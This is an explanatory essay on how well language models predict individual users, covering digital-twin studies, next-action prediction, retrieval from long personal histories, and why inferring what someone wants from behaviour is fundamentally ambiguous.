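Park and colleagues found a clear improvement on both counts. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, it matched the person on 61% of questions and its own generic answer on 75%. With the interview and survey, it matched the person on 73% and its generic answer on 64%. It also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction based on demographics. This is the best evidence that a current model can predict the individual rather than the stereotype, at least on questions the personal data bears on. It's hard to say how much of the improvement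 is due to the model, because both the model and the questions differ from those in the Columbia study.

In the Columbia study, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues also found gaps in accuracy by education and income, but with the fuller data these were no larger than the gaps in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. Some people may be harder to predict because their answers change more.

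Peng and colleagues also found that the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more comfortable with algorithms making hiring decisions. These differences may come from pretraining or post-training. Park and colleagues found almost no lean to the left or right on questions about political ideology, though they did not test attitudes to technology.

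Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not, and they lacked some well-known quirks of human choice. For example, people tend to stick with whatever option is preselected. The twins reproduced this effect strongly in a famous experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new test of it. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys did not make their twins' choices in the money games less rational. Fine-tuning a model on other participants' choices made the twins too generous instead.

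### Whether the limit is the model or the data

Poor predictions could mean that the model fails to use the data it was given, or that the data doesn't contain the answer. To find out which, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They trained it separately for each outcome, using other participants' answers to the same question. The twins were not given any such answers.

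Even with the full personal data and 650 participants to learn from, XGBoost had a correlation below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 participants, and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75. So the language model extracted a useful amount of information without any training on the question, and much of the information it lacked was probably not in the data in a usable form. But a few hundred participants is a small sample for learning from more than 500 questions, so a larger training set might reveal more.

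*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) used the same dataset and corrected the twins' answers statistically. Its method estimates how the twins' answers to different questions are related, then combines this with the person's real answers to some of the questions. The correction helped with all thirteen ways of building the twins. The best result came from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, whose correlation rose from 0.058 to 0.299, so even the best corrected twins were only moderately good at distinguishing people.

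Much higher figures are possible when the questions resemble the data. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German panel survey that covers employment, family, household equipment and time use. They tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the same survey. Of the three models they used, all with public parameters, Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590. This correlation is calculated across people, like the Columbia study's 0.197, and is three times as high.

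Household surveys ask many questions whose answers depend on one another. Employment status, for example, strongly affects how people spend their weekdays. Opinions about a scenario that a participant has never seen are less closely related to anything in the record, so we can't conclude that the German twins are three times as good.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied the amount of data. Accuracy and correlation both rose with each addition, but the gains shrank after the twins had three quarters of the available questions. Asking the models to reason before answering improved correlation but not accuracy, so it helped to rank people without bringing the models' answers closer to the people's own.

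A user's messages are usually less informative than a questionnaire. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with the same models' answers without any posts and with typical scores in the population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait, for whom guessing the average is nearly right.

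In a separate test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the person's actual personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could turn these into mostly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so at least part of its difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. The study used GPT-4 and versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models of 2026 are much more capable and might read the posts better. But someone who posts mainly about football may reveal little about how anxious they are, however much they post.

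### Whether twins can stand in for people

A digital twin can be useful in research without being accurate about every individual. Suppose a company wants to know the average opinion of its customers. It could ask some of them and use twins to estimate the rest, correcting for bias by comparing the twins with the customers who did answer. How many fewer people it needs to ask depends on how well the twins predict which customers are above or below the average. In the usual statistical treatment, if the correlation between the twins' answers and the customers' answers is r, and twins are available for an unlimited number of customers, the company can ask at most a fraction r² fewer people without losing precision. That is 4% fewer for r = 0.20 and about 35% fewer for r = 0.59.

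Wang, Hunt and colleagues examined this question in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), using 12 behavioural studies based on Twin-2K-500. The digital twins could reproduce the average results but provided little information about who differed from the average. The researchers then tried a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other's views, an easier case because each person's party is obviously relevant. They also compared different models and participant descriptions, and found that newer models and richer descriptions improved some results, but neither reliably reduced the number of people a researcher would need to ask.

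Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions among the participants would leave the average unchanged. The MAUVE score had the same weakness. A company that serves a million users can do well with a model of the average user, but an individual user gets no benefit from personalisation that would have worked equally well with someone else's data.

### Predicting what someone does next

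All of these twins answered questions, but it is more useful for an assistant to predict what its user will do. Observed behaviour may also be better evidence than what people say about themselves, and Park and colleagues suggest recording it as one way to improve predictions in the money games.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) uses the phone records of 20 people over four weeks in March and April 2021. The records contain 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use. A vision-language model turned them into some 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening an app or scrolling through a feed, each covering about 15 seconds. The task was to predict the next 8 actions, or roughly two minutes of phone use, from the last 16.

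The researchers built LongNAP on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model. The system reasons about what the user is doing, searches a memory of earlier activity, and then makes a prediction. They trained a separate copy for each person on the first two weeks of data, used the third week to tune it, and tested it on the fourth.

Gemini 3.0 Flash then scored the similarity between the predicted and actual actions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the two sequences mostly involve the same actions, though the details or order may differ. One prediction scored 0.6 because it correctly predicted that the user would open a dashboard and examine charts but got the specific clicks wrong. Another scored 0 because it predicted music videos when the user was examining charts.

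LongNAP scored at least 0.5 on 17.1% of its predictions. Shaikh and colleagues measured its confidence by having it make 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how similar they were. In the most confident tenth of cases, 25.9% of predictions reached 0.5. When they counted a case as successful if any of the 20 predictions reached 0.5, the success rate was 36.3%, so even with 20 attempts the system usually failed to describe the next two minutes.

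These figures are better than they may look, since a phone user could do thousands of different things next. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash when it could look up examples from the same person's past. However, the researchers trained LongNAP to maximise the same judge's score, so it may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. A separate comparison in which two of the researchers chose the closer prediction also favoured LongNAP, though their own blind spots could have affected their choices.

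Some people were much more predictable than others, with average scores between 0.30 and 0.46. Training on the individual also mattered. When Shaikh and colleagues trained the system on ten people and tested it on five new ones, its advantage over Gemini fell from 39% to 13%, even though it could still search each new person's history. This is some evidence against Altman's ideal, in which a model that is never retrained would learn everything about a user from context. But the comparison used a small model trained on only ten people, and no one has yet run the same test with the strongest models of 2026.

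An assistant's user often chooses from a short list, unlike a phone's owner, who might do anything next. In *DRACULA* (2026), GPT-5 predicts which actions people will select for an AI agent that researches a topic for them. GPT-5 predicted considerably better with the person's own past selections than with selections pooled from all users. Adding what the person had said about their intent and expertise did not significantly improve the predictions further. Rules that GPT-5 wrote to summarise a person's preferences predicted their choices better than rules the person had written, but neither did better than the list of past choices.

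## How assistants find what matters in a long personal history

A list of someone's past choices helps to predict the next choice because the past choices resemble it. But most of what people tell an assistant doesn't resemble the later requests it could help with. Suppose a user comparing travel insurance policies mentions that she has to declare chronic kidney disease. Four months and two hundred conversations later, she asks for a high-protein meal plan. Doctors often advise people with chronic kidney disease to eat less protein, although patients on dialysis may need more. The assistant should ask which applies to her, but it has no particular reason to unless the model receives her earlier remark along with her request.

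### Four ways to supply a history

The simplest method is to put the whole history in the prompt, so that the model works from every message the user has sent, as in the ideal Altman described. But the developer pays to process the entire history for every reply, the model has to pick out one remark about kidneys from everything else, and a long history may not fit. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on histories of up to 500 conversations, or about 620,000 tokens. One of those models, Qwen-3.5-27B, has room for 262,144.

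An assistant can instead retrieve a few past conversations for each request. A separate network, the embedding model, turns every stored conversation into a list of numbers (a vector) and does the same with the new request. A program then compares the request q with each conversation s by their cosine similarity,

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|),

where q · s multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |q| and |s| are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program puts the most similar conversations into the prompt, often five or ten of them, and the model sees nothing of the rest.

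A third method is to keep a written profile. A language model reads each conversation and adds to or corrects a page of notes, which is included with later requests. A line such as "has chronic kidney disease" takes up only a few tokens. However, the model writes the notes before the user's next question is known, so it may leave out something that later matters. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model write profiles of Reddit users to predict which arguments would change their minds. (They are a different group from the researchers who built digital twins from two-hour interviews.) They instructed the model to turn specific events into higher-level traits and to avoid low-level details. Such a profile of the traveller might record that she plans carefully and reads the small print, but omit her kidney disease.

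The fourth method represents a user's history with numbers instead of words. Developers train a network on many users' records, and it compresses each history into a vector, called a user embedding, that helps predict what the person will click on or buy. An embedding is compact and can capture habits that nobody has put into words. But it keeps only what helps with those predictions, and the user can't read it to check whether it reflects her kidney disease.

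Many systems combine these methods. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories in 2024, for example, and in April 2025 extended its memory to the user's past conversations. Also in 2025, Omar Shaikh, who led the study of phone records, and others published a more ambitious design called the general user model. It takes in any observation of what someone does on a computer, such as a screenshot, and maintains a list of statements about that person, each with a level of confidence. An update has three steps:

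1. **Propose.** A model reads the new observation and writes statements that might explain it. From the insurance form, it might propose "has chronic kidney disease" with high confidence and "is planning a long trip" with less.
2. **Retrieve.** The system looks up existing statements that bear on the new ones, such as "has no health problems".
3. **Revise.** The model compares the old statements with the new evidence, then rewrites them or changes its confidence in them.

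This resembles Bayesian updating, with the old statements as the prior, although the model estimates the confidence levels itself instead of calculating them by Bayes' rule. Once the list of statements is too long to include in full, the assistant still has to search it for the right one when the user asks for a meal plan.

### Why similarity search misses the kidney disease

In a toy version of the meal-plan example, each text has a vector of three numbers, which stand for how much the text is about travel, food and illness. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity is q · s.

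| Text | Travel | Food | Illness | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a high-protein meal plan | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Conversation about lentil soup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Conversation about travel insurance | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

If the user has had at least five conversations about cooking and the assistant retrieves only five conversations, it will miss the one about insurance. Real embeddings have the same tendency, though they contain hundreds of numbers or more, without such clear meanings.

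Okite and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from how embedding models learn. Contriever, the embedding model in their main retrieval tests, was trained on pairs of passages cut from the same document. Training moved the vectors of each pair closer together and pushed other vectors away. Passages from the same document usually share a subject, so a small distance between vectors comes to indicate a shared subject. But the assistant needs information that helps with a person's actual task, whatever subject that information covers. Library and information scientists call this *situational relevance*.

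Tests of personalisation have mostly hidden this problem. Okite and colleagues measured how often the conversation a model needs is more similar to the request than another conversation chosen at random from the same history. A result of 50% would mean that similarity doesn't help. The figure was between 91% and 99% on three of the four existing benchmarks they examined, and 61% on the fourth. A system that only matches subjects can therefore score well on most of these benchmarks and still miss facts like the kidney disease.

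### LUCid: finding a fact on another subject

Okite and colleagues built LUCid to remove this help. It contains 1,936 requests for which a good answer depends on the user's age group, location, religion, health, field of work or preferred style of communication. The request doesn't state this attribute, but earlier conversations reveal it indirectly. For each request, the researchers picked the revealing conversations that were least similar to it, then filled the rest of the history with conversations on similar subjects containing no personal information. On the 895 hardest requests, the relevant conversation was more similar to the request than a random one only 22% of the time.

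The first test used search alone on histories of 200 conversations. Standard retrieval with Contriever put a relevant conversation in the first ten results for 34% of all requests, but for only 0.8% of the hard ones. Each hard request depends on a single conversation, so picking ten at random would have found it about 5% of the time. The best of six embedding models found it 5.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

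Searching notes worked better than searching the conversations themselves, at least when the system could return many results. One system summarised the history into notes on separate topics and searched those. On the hard requests, it found the relevant information in its first thirty results 51% of the time, compared with 1% for standard retrieval, but in its first ten only 8% of the time. A short note about kidney disease is presumably easier to match to a request than a long conversation that is mostly about insurance.

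Asking a language model to rank the search results did not solve the problem. Okite and colleagues gave models 30 conversations, including the relevant one, and asked them to rank the conversations by their importance for a personalised answer. On the hard requests, Qwen-3.5-27B put the right conversation in its top ten 13% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 8% of the time, whereas a random order would have done so a third of the time. The researchers then explained in the prompt that a conversation on an unrelated subject may be important if it would change the answer. With this advice, Qwen rose to 35%, which is about as good as chance, and GPT-5.4-mini to 12%.

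The last test removed search and put the user's side of a 50-conversation history into the prompt. Another model judged whether each answer suited the hidden attribute, and in a sample of 100 answers, its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

| Model | No history | All 50 conversations | Only the relevant ones | Attribute stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 46.1% | 49.0% | 74.4% | 95.4% |
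| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 49.3% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.4% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7% | 57.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% |

Most of the models did little better with the history than without it. The last two columns differ because the models often failed to infer the user's attribute even when they had the relevant conversation. Religion was the hardest attribute to infer. On average across the four models, 55% of answers suited the user's religion when the model had the relevant conversation, and almost all did when the prompt named the religion.

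Okite and colleagues also varied the length of the history for Qwen-3.5-27B. Its accuracy was 74.4% with only the relevant conversations, 60.3% with a history of 5 conversations, 54.2% with 10 and 47.5% with 200, close to the 46.1% it scored with no history. Half the benefit of the relevant conversations was gone by the time the prompt reached about 1,000 tokens, which is short for any current model. The model therefore seems to have trouble recognising which remark matters, and a larger context window alone would not fix that.

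These were small or mid-sized models, and Qwen answered without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly improved how models used evidence in the experiments with invented proteins, so it may help here too. LUCid is an artificial test with fictional users, designed to be hard. It shows what happens when the subject of a conversation doesn't indicate its importance, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into this.

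### When more history helps

The additional conversations in LUCid contain nothing useful about the user, but those in a real history might. Three other studies from 2026 varied the amount of real history, with conflicting results. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of people who watch videos and shop on the same platform. Park and colleagues used posts and comments by people who debate on Reddit. *CoPA* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

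| Study | Task | Change in the history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pick the product a shopper bought | 60 to 240 records | DeepSeek-R1 went from 24.2% to 23.8% correct, Qwen3 from 22.7% to 21.9% |
| Park and colleagues | Predict whether a comment will change someone's mind | Latest 10 to latest 500 posts and comments | Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score fell from 0.37 to 0.26 |
| Su and colleagues | Answer a question in a way that suits the person asking | A few earlier questions to all of them | The full history gave the largest gain |

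Yang and colleagues collected 5,648 shopping sessions that began with a vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and ended in a purchase within half an hour. The model must pick the purchased product from about 14 that the shopper looked at, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. The comparison of 60 and 240 records used 500 of these sessions, and the declines in accuracy amount to only two and four sessions, which is too few to show that the extra records did harm.

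The extra records, those beyond the first 60, were also the least promising. To choose the first 60, the researchers took records from the same product category as the search, putting purchases ahead of items the shopper had only viewed, and filled any remaining places with recent activity. The average shopper had 187 records, so a limit of 240 was enough to cover many people's entire history.

The records may not have contained much more that could help identify the right product. Yang and colleagues asked people to do the same task for 100 of the sessions. People picked the right product 34% of the time from the vague search, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. With the shopper's last, more specific search, people were right 40% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 38% of the time. Some purchases probably depend on things that left no trace in the records, such as a friend's advice.

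Park and colleagues used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to comments that change it. They selected each person's history by date alone, and someone's most recent Reddit posts and comments may have nothing to do with the opinion under discussion. With the latest ten, Llama-3.3-70B had a higher F1 score (0.37) than with no history (0.33), but with 500 it did worse than with none. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, did worse with raw history than without it at every length tested, and adding more had no consistent effect.

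Half of the posts in the test set came with 71 or fewer earlier records, so going from 100 to 500 records affected only people with long histories. F1 also depends on how often a model answers yes, so a model that starts predicting a change of mind less often can score lower even if it still ranks the comments in the same order. The decline for Llama-3.3-70B may partly reflect this, as well as distraction.

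In CoPA, full histories were short, averaging 28 to 41 questions per person, and the task made nearly all of each history relevant. Su and colleagues looked at cases where the asker accepted a different answer from the one most voters preferred, and had language models suggest reasons. From these they derived six qualities, including how credible the person needs an answer to be and how much complexity suits them. Questions about tax and trains can both reveal that someone likes worked examples, whereas only one of the traveller's two hundred conversations reveals her kidney disease.

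CoPA's scoring also favours a longer history. A language model reads up to 50 of the person's recent interactions and writes a profile of what they want on each of the six qualities, and another model scores the answer against that profile. Giving the answering model more of the history therefore gives it more of the material behind the scoring, so part of the gain from a full history comes from matching another model's interpretation of that history. The profile does capture some of what people want. When the researchers built it only from earlier interactions, the answer that the person accepted scored higher than the most popular one in 51% to 55% of cases and tied with it in another 18% to 26%.

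More history seems to help when most of it is relevant to the task, and to stop helping when the prompt already contains the best records or when nobody has selected the records for relevance. The three studies used different models and none varied these conditions separately, so their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

### Training a system to use the history

The fourth method did comparatively well in the shopping study. Yang and colleagues trained UniSAR, a recommender that represents a person's searches and purchases as vectors, on past records from the platform. For the vague searches, adding the shopper's history raised UniSAR's accuracy from 14.1% to 25.9%. GPT-5.2, which understood the products and the search better to begin with, improved only from 23.8% to 25.6%. When the researchers replaced the products the shopper had viewed with random ones, GPT-5.2 was right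 96% of the time and UniSAR 81%, because the task then mostly required understanding what the search meant.

Park and colleagues trained language models to select and summarise evidence. They first trained a model to write user profiles that lead to accurate predictions. Nobody had labelled which of a Reddit user's old comments were useful for predicting changes of mind, so they had to estimate this. They randomly divided each user's records into groups of five, had the trained model write profiles from each group, and checked how well another model could predict the user's reactions from each profile. A record scored highly if profiles based on it led to good predictions. They then used these scores to train a second model to write search queries that find high-scoring records.

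The complete system raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score to 0.47, from 0.33 with no history and 0.42 with retrieved records but no profile. Most of the improvement came from training the model that writes the profiles. With the trained model, even randomly chosen records gave a score of 0.43. The benefit for GPT-4o-mini is doubtful, because its F1 score rose slightly but it became slightly worse at ranking successful comments above unsuccessful ones.

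The scores also provide evidence from real histories that sharing a subject with a post is a poor guide to whether a record is useful. When Park and colleagues compared the most and least useful records for the same post, the least useful one was more often on the post's topic. However, the three prediction models disagreed almost completely about which records were useful. Park and colleagues conclude that different models need different evidence, but the scores may also be noisy, because each one is based on only nine profiles.

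Park and colleagues' search method suggests a way to find the kidney disease. Before searching, a model writes a question about something the post leaves out, such as what the user values regarding government intervention. For the meal plan, the question might be "Does the user have a medical condition?" In the toy example, a query only about illness has the vector (0, 0, 1). Its similarity is 0.28 to the insurance conversation and 0 to the lentil soup, so the search now returns the right conversation. But Park and colleagues also train the model to include details from the post in the query. "Does the user have a medical condition that affects what she can eat?" might have the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.22 to the insurance conversation and 0.60 to the soup, so the search returns the soup again.

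Agents that search repeatedly have a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues let models reason and search a shopper's records before choosing a product. When the shopper's query was vague, the records the models retrieved scored 81 out of 100 for relevance to the models' own searches, but only 49 for usefulness to the shopper's goal. Letting models search this way raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average. A simpler method, having GPT-4.1 first use the history to rewrite the vague query to be more specific, raised it by 1.7.

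### Whether to consult the history at all

A request for the boiling point of water needs no history, and an assistant that searches the user's history anyway may find something distracting. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant history by giving models another shopper's records. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between the product a shopper had bought and one other, it was right 70.8% of the time with no history, 68.1% with a stranger's history and 83.1% with the shopper's own.

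The LUCid results indicate where looking is most worthwhile. These are averages over the four models:

| Attribute the answer depends on | Suitable with no history | Suitable with the relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 10% | 83% |
| Religion | 25% | 55% |
| Field of work | 26% | 58% |
| Style of communication | 40% | 77% |
| Age group | 66% | 75% |
| Health condition | 74% | 84% |

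Without a user's history, the models tended to answer as if the user lived in the United States or another Western country, so searching the history helps a lot with a request about mobile phone networks. Their health advice was usually cautious enough to suit people with many different conditions. For example, a generic meal plan might include a warning for people with kidney disease. Searching for health information therefore improves answers only a little on average, but an unsuitable answer about health can do far more damage than a list of the wrong phone companies. The decision to search should depend on both the average improvement and the possible harm.

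Models don't always use a relevant fact even when they have it. Okite and colleagues told the models outright that a user was a teenager and asked for film recommendations. Only 23% of Qwen's answers and 55% of Gemini's were suitable, though a single unexplained R-rated film was enough to make an answer unsuitable.

A developer could avoid the search for a few kinds of fact. If a short list of medical conditions were included with every request about food, exercise or medicine, the model's input would mention the user's kidney disease when she asks for her meal plan. But the developer would have to choose those kinds of fact in advance, and the list would also be included where it doesn't belong, such as when she asks about a birthday cake for somebody else.

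## Why predicting a person is not the same as knowing what they want

Suppose a system like LongNAP, which learned people's habits from their phone records, always predicted correctly. It might predict that one user will scroll through videos in bed until 1 a.m. tonight, as she does every night. An assistant with this prediction could recommend better videos or offer to lock her phone at 11. The prediction is correct whichever she would prefer, so the assistant can't use it to choose between them.

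The fourth step of the chain, from knowing a user to knowing what she wants, therefore depends on what we mean by "wants" as well as on accurate prediction.

### Five senses of "want"

Suppose that at half past midnight the same user types "find me something to watch".

| Sense of "what she wants" | In this case | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| The literal request | The name of something to watch | Her words |
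| Its purpose | To wind down before sleep | The hour, and what she did after similar requests |
| Unstated standards | Nothing frightening, and on a service she pays for | Past complaints, since people seldom mention a standard until something breaks it |
| Settled preferences | Documentaries over comedies | Her viewing history |
| What she would endorse on reflection | To be asleep by midnight on work nights | What she says when she isn't tired, if she has ever said it |

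Her purpose and her unstated standards make up her intent. A gripping three-hour documentary would fit her literal request and her settled preferences, but it would defeat her purpose and keep her up until half past three.

Much of the evidence about individual users concerns settled preferences. The shopping study, for example, scored models on whether they could name the product a shopper bought, not on whether she was glad she bought it. A model may therefore know what its user wants in the sense of what she will buy, without knowing what she will be glad to have bought.

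### What developers ask models to look for

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The section on helpfulness lists several things for Claude to attend to, including three kinds of want. One is *immediate desires*, the specific outcomes a person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal a reply. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

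*Final goals* are the motives behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. *Background desiderata* are implicit standards, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. Anthropic notes that a user might not mention these even if asked about her goals, so a clarifying question won't always reveal them.

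Anthropic also lists autonomy and wellbeing, which affect what Claude should do once it has understood the request. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to fix it her way. It should give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Her reliance on Claude is considered healthy if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and against guessing a user's age from inconclusive evidence.

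OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The revised Spec has five core values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models must understand what developers and OpenAI intend, as well as what users intend.

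According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's revision added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of people's intentions and preferences. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already let a user's history or other contextual cues override some default instructions without the user saying so. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrode the default against swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the new text with the old and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

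Anthropic and OpenAI both want models to consider more than the literal words of a request and to leave people in control of their own decisions. But Anthropic's idea of autonomy is mainly a right to decide, while OpenAI's idea of human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These ideas can lead to different responses. When the user asks for something to watch at half past midnight, respecting her right to decide means recommending something, while strengthening her ability to choose might mean mentioning the time.

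OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, OpenAI has to tell different wants apart, because some hours benefit a user and others don't, and a log of when she used ChatGPT could look the same in both cases.

### One behaviour, many possible wants

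Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what people want from what they do. In their model, a reward function R scores every action in every situation, and so represents what a person wants. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

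p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so the observer can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her longer.

The user who scrolls until one shows how two different pairs can produce the same policy. Suppose she watches another video whenever

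e > w × c,

where e is her enjoyment of the video, c is what it costs her in tiredness the next day, and w is the weight she gives to the next day when she decides. Her enjoyment starts at 1 at eleven o'clock and falls to 0.5 by one, as the good videos run out.

| Explanation | Cost (c) | Weight (w) | w × c | When she stops | True value of a video at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to scroll and plans well | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | One o'clock | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
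| She wants to sleep and plans badly | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | One o'clock | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Her behaviour depends only on the product of w and c, which is the same in both rows, so another hundred nights of scrolling would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change the odds between the explanations. Yet if she plans well, locking her phone at eleven would take away something she values, and if she plans badly, every video an assistant recommends makes her worse off.

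Other behaviour might help distinguish the good planner from the bad one. Suppose someone offers her an app at lunchtime that locks the phone at eleven. Both the enjoyment and the tiredness now lie in the future, so if she is a bad planner of this kind, she gives each a quarter of its proper weight. She compares 0.25 × 1 with 0.25 × 2 and accepts the app. If she is a good planner, she compares 1 with 0.5 and declines. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, built methods that infer preferences and biases of this sort together.

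The lunchtime test works because it considers only two kinds of planner. If we allow any planner, she might have accepted the app because she enjoys installing apps, or for no reason. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Even complete knowledge of what someone does therefore can't rule out any reward function.

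The consequences for an assistant could be severe. Regret is the difference between the best result a person could have had and the result she got, both measured by her own reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under at least one reward function that fits her behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

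Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest pair would identify the right planner and reward, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any pair that fits a person's behaviour contains a description of that behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple:

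- **She wants nothing.** Every action scores 0, and the planner ignores the scores and outputs what she does.
- **She wants exactly what she does.** Whatever she does scores 1 and everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
- **She wants to avoid exactly what she does.** Whatever she does scores −1 and everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score.

A believable account of a person requires a longer program because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A believable account must specify to what extent each price was a mistake, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every believable pair is more complex than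 the absurd ones, but they haven't proved it, and their arguments are mostly qualitative.

They do prove that simplicity can't separate a believable account of a person from its mirror image, in which all her desires are reversed and her planner works against them. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the description. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language in which the right answer has the shortest description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

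A video feed that counts every minute watched as a minute wanted assumes that a person wants to do exactly what she does, and her viewing records can never provide evidence against that assumption. Economists use a milder version when they infer preferences from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a decent approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

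Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether looking inside a person would reveal what they want. Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win his money and think, based on her cards, that she is ahead. Or she may be in love with him, think from his confidence that he is ahead, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a computer program, we could find out by reading her code, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. Nobody can read a user's brain this way. We would probably find out by watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann say this would already involve making many assumptions about how people behave.

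### What people's own words add

People make assumptions about what others want all day and are often right. If a friend says that she was up until one again and feels dreadful, we assume she didn't want to feel dreadful. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no one could deduce them from observed behaviour alone.

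A language model learns from more than behaviour. Its training text is full of people saying what they want, explaining their choices, regretting them, and judging whether other people's explanations are convincing. A model that predicts this text well has to reflect how people usually interpret one another. Its prior over explanations is therefore closer to an ordinary reader's than to one that favours short computer programs, and it gives almost no weight to the explanation that everyone wants the opposite of what they seem to want.

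What a user says can also help distinguish between explanations that fit her habits equally well. Suppose the two explanations for her scrolling start out equally likely. In a given week, someone who wants to sleep but plans badly might complain about having stayed up with probability 0.4, and someone who is content with her evenings with probability 0.05. A single complaint then raises the probability that she wants to sleep from 50% to 89%, whereas more nights of scrolling would leave it at 50%.

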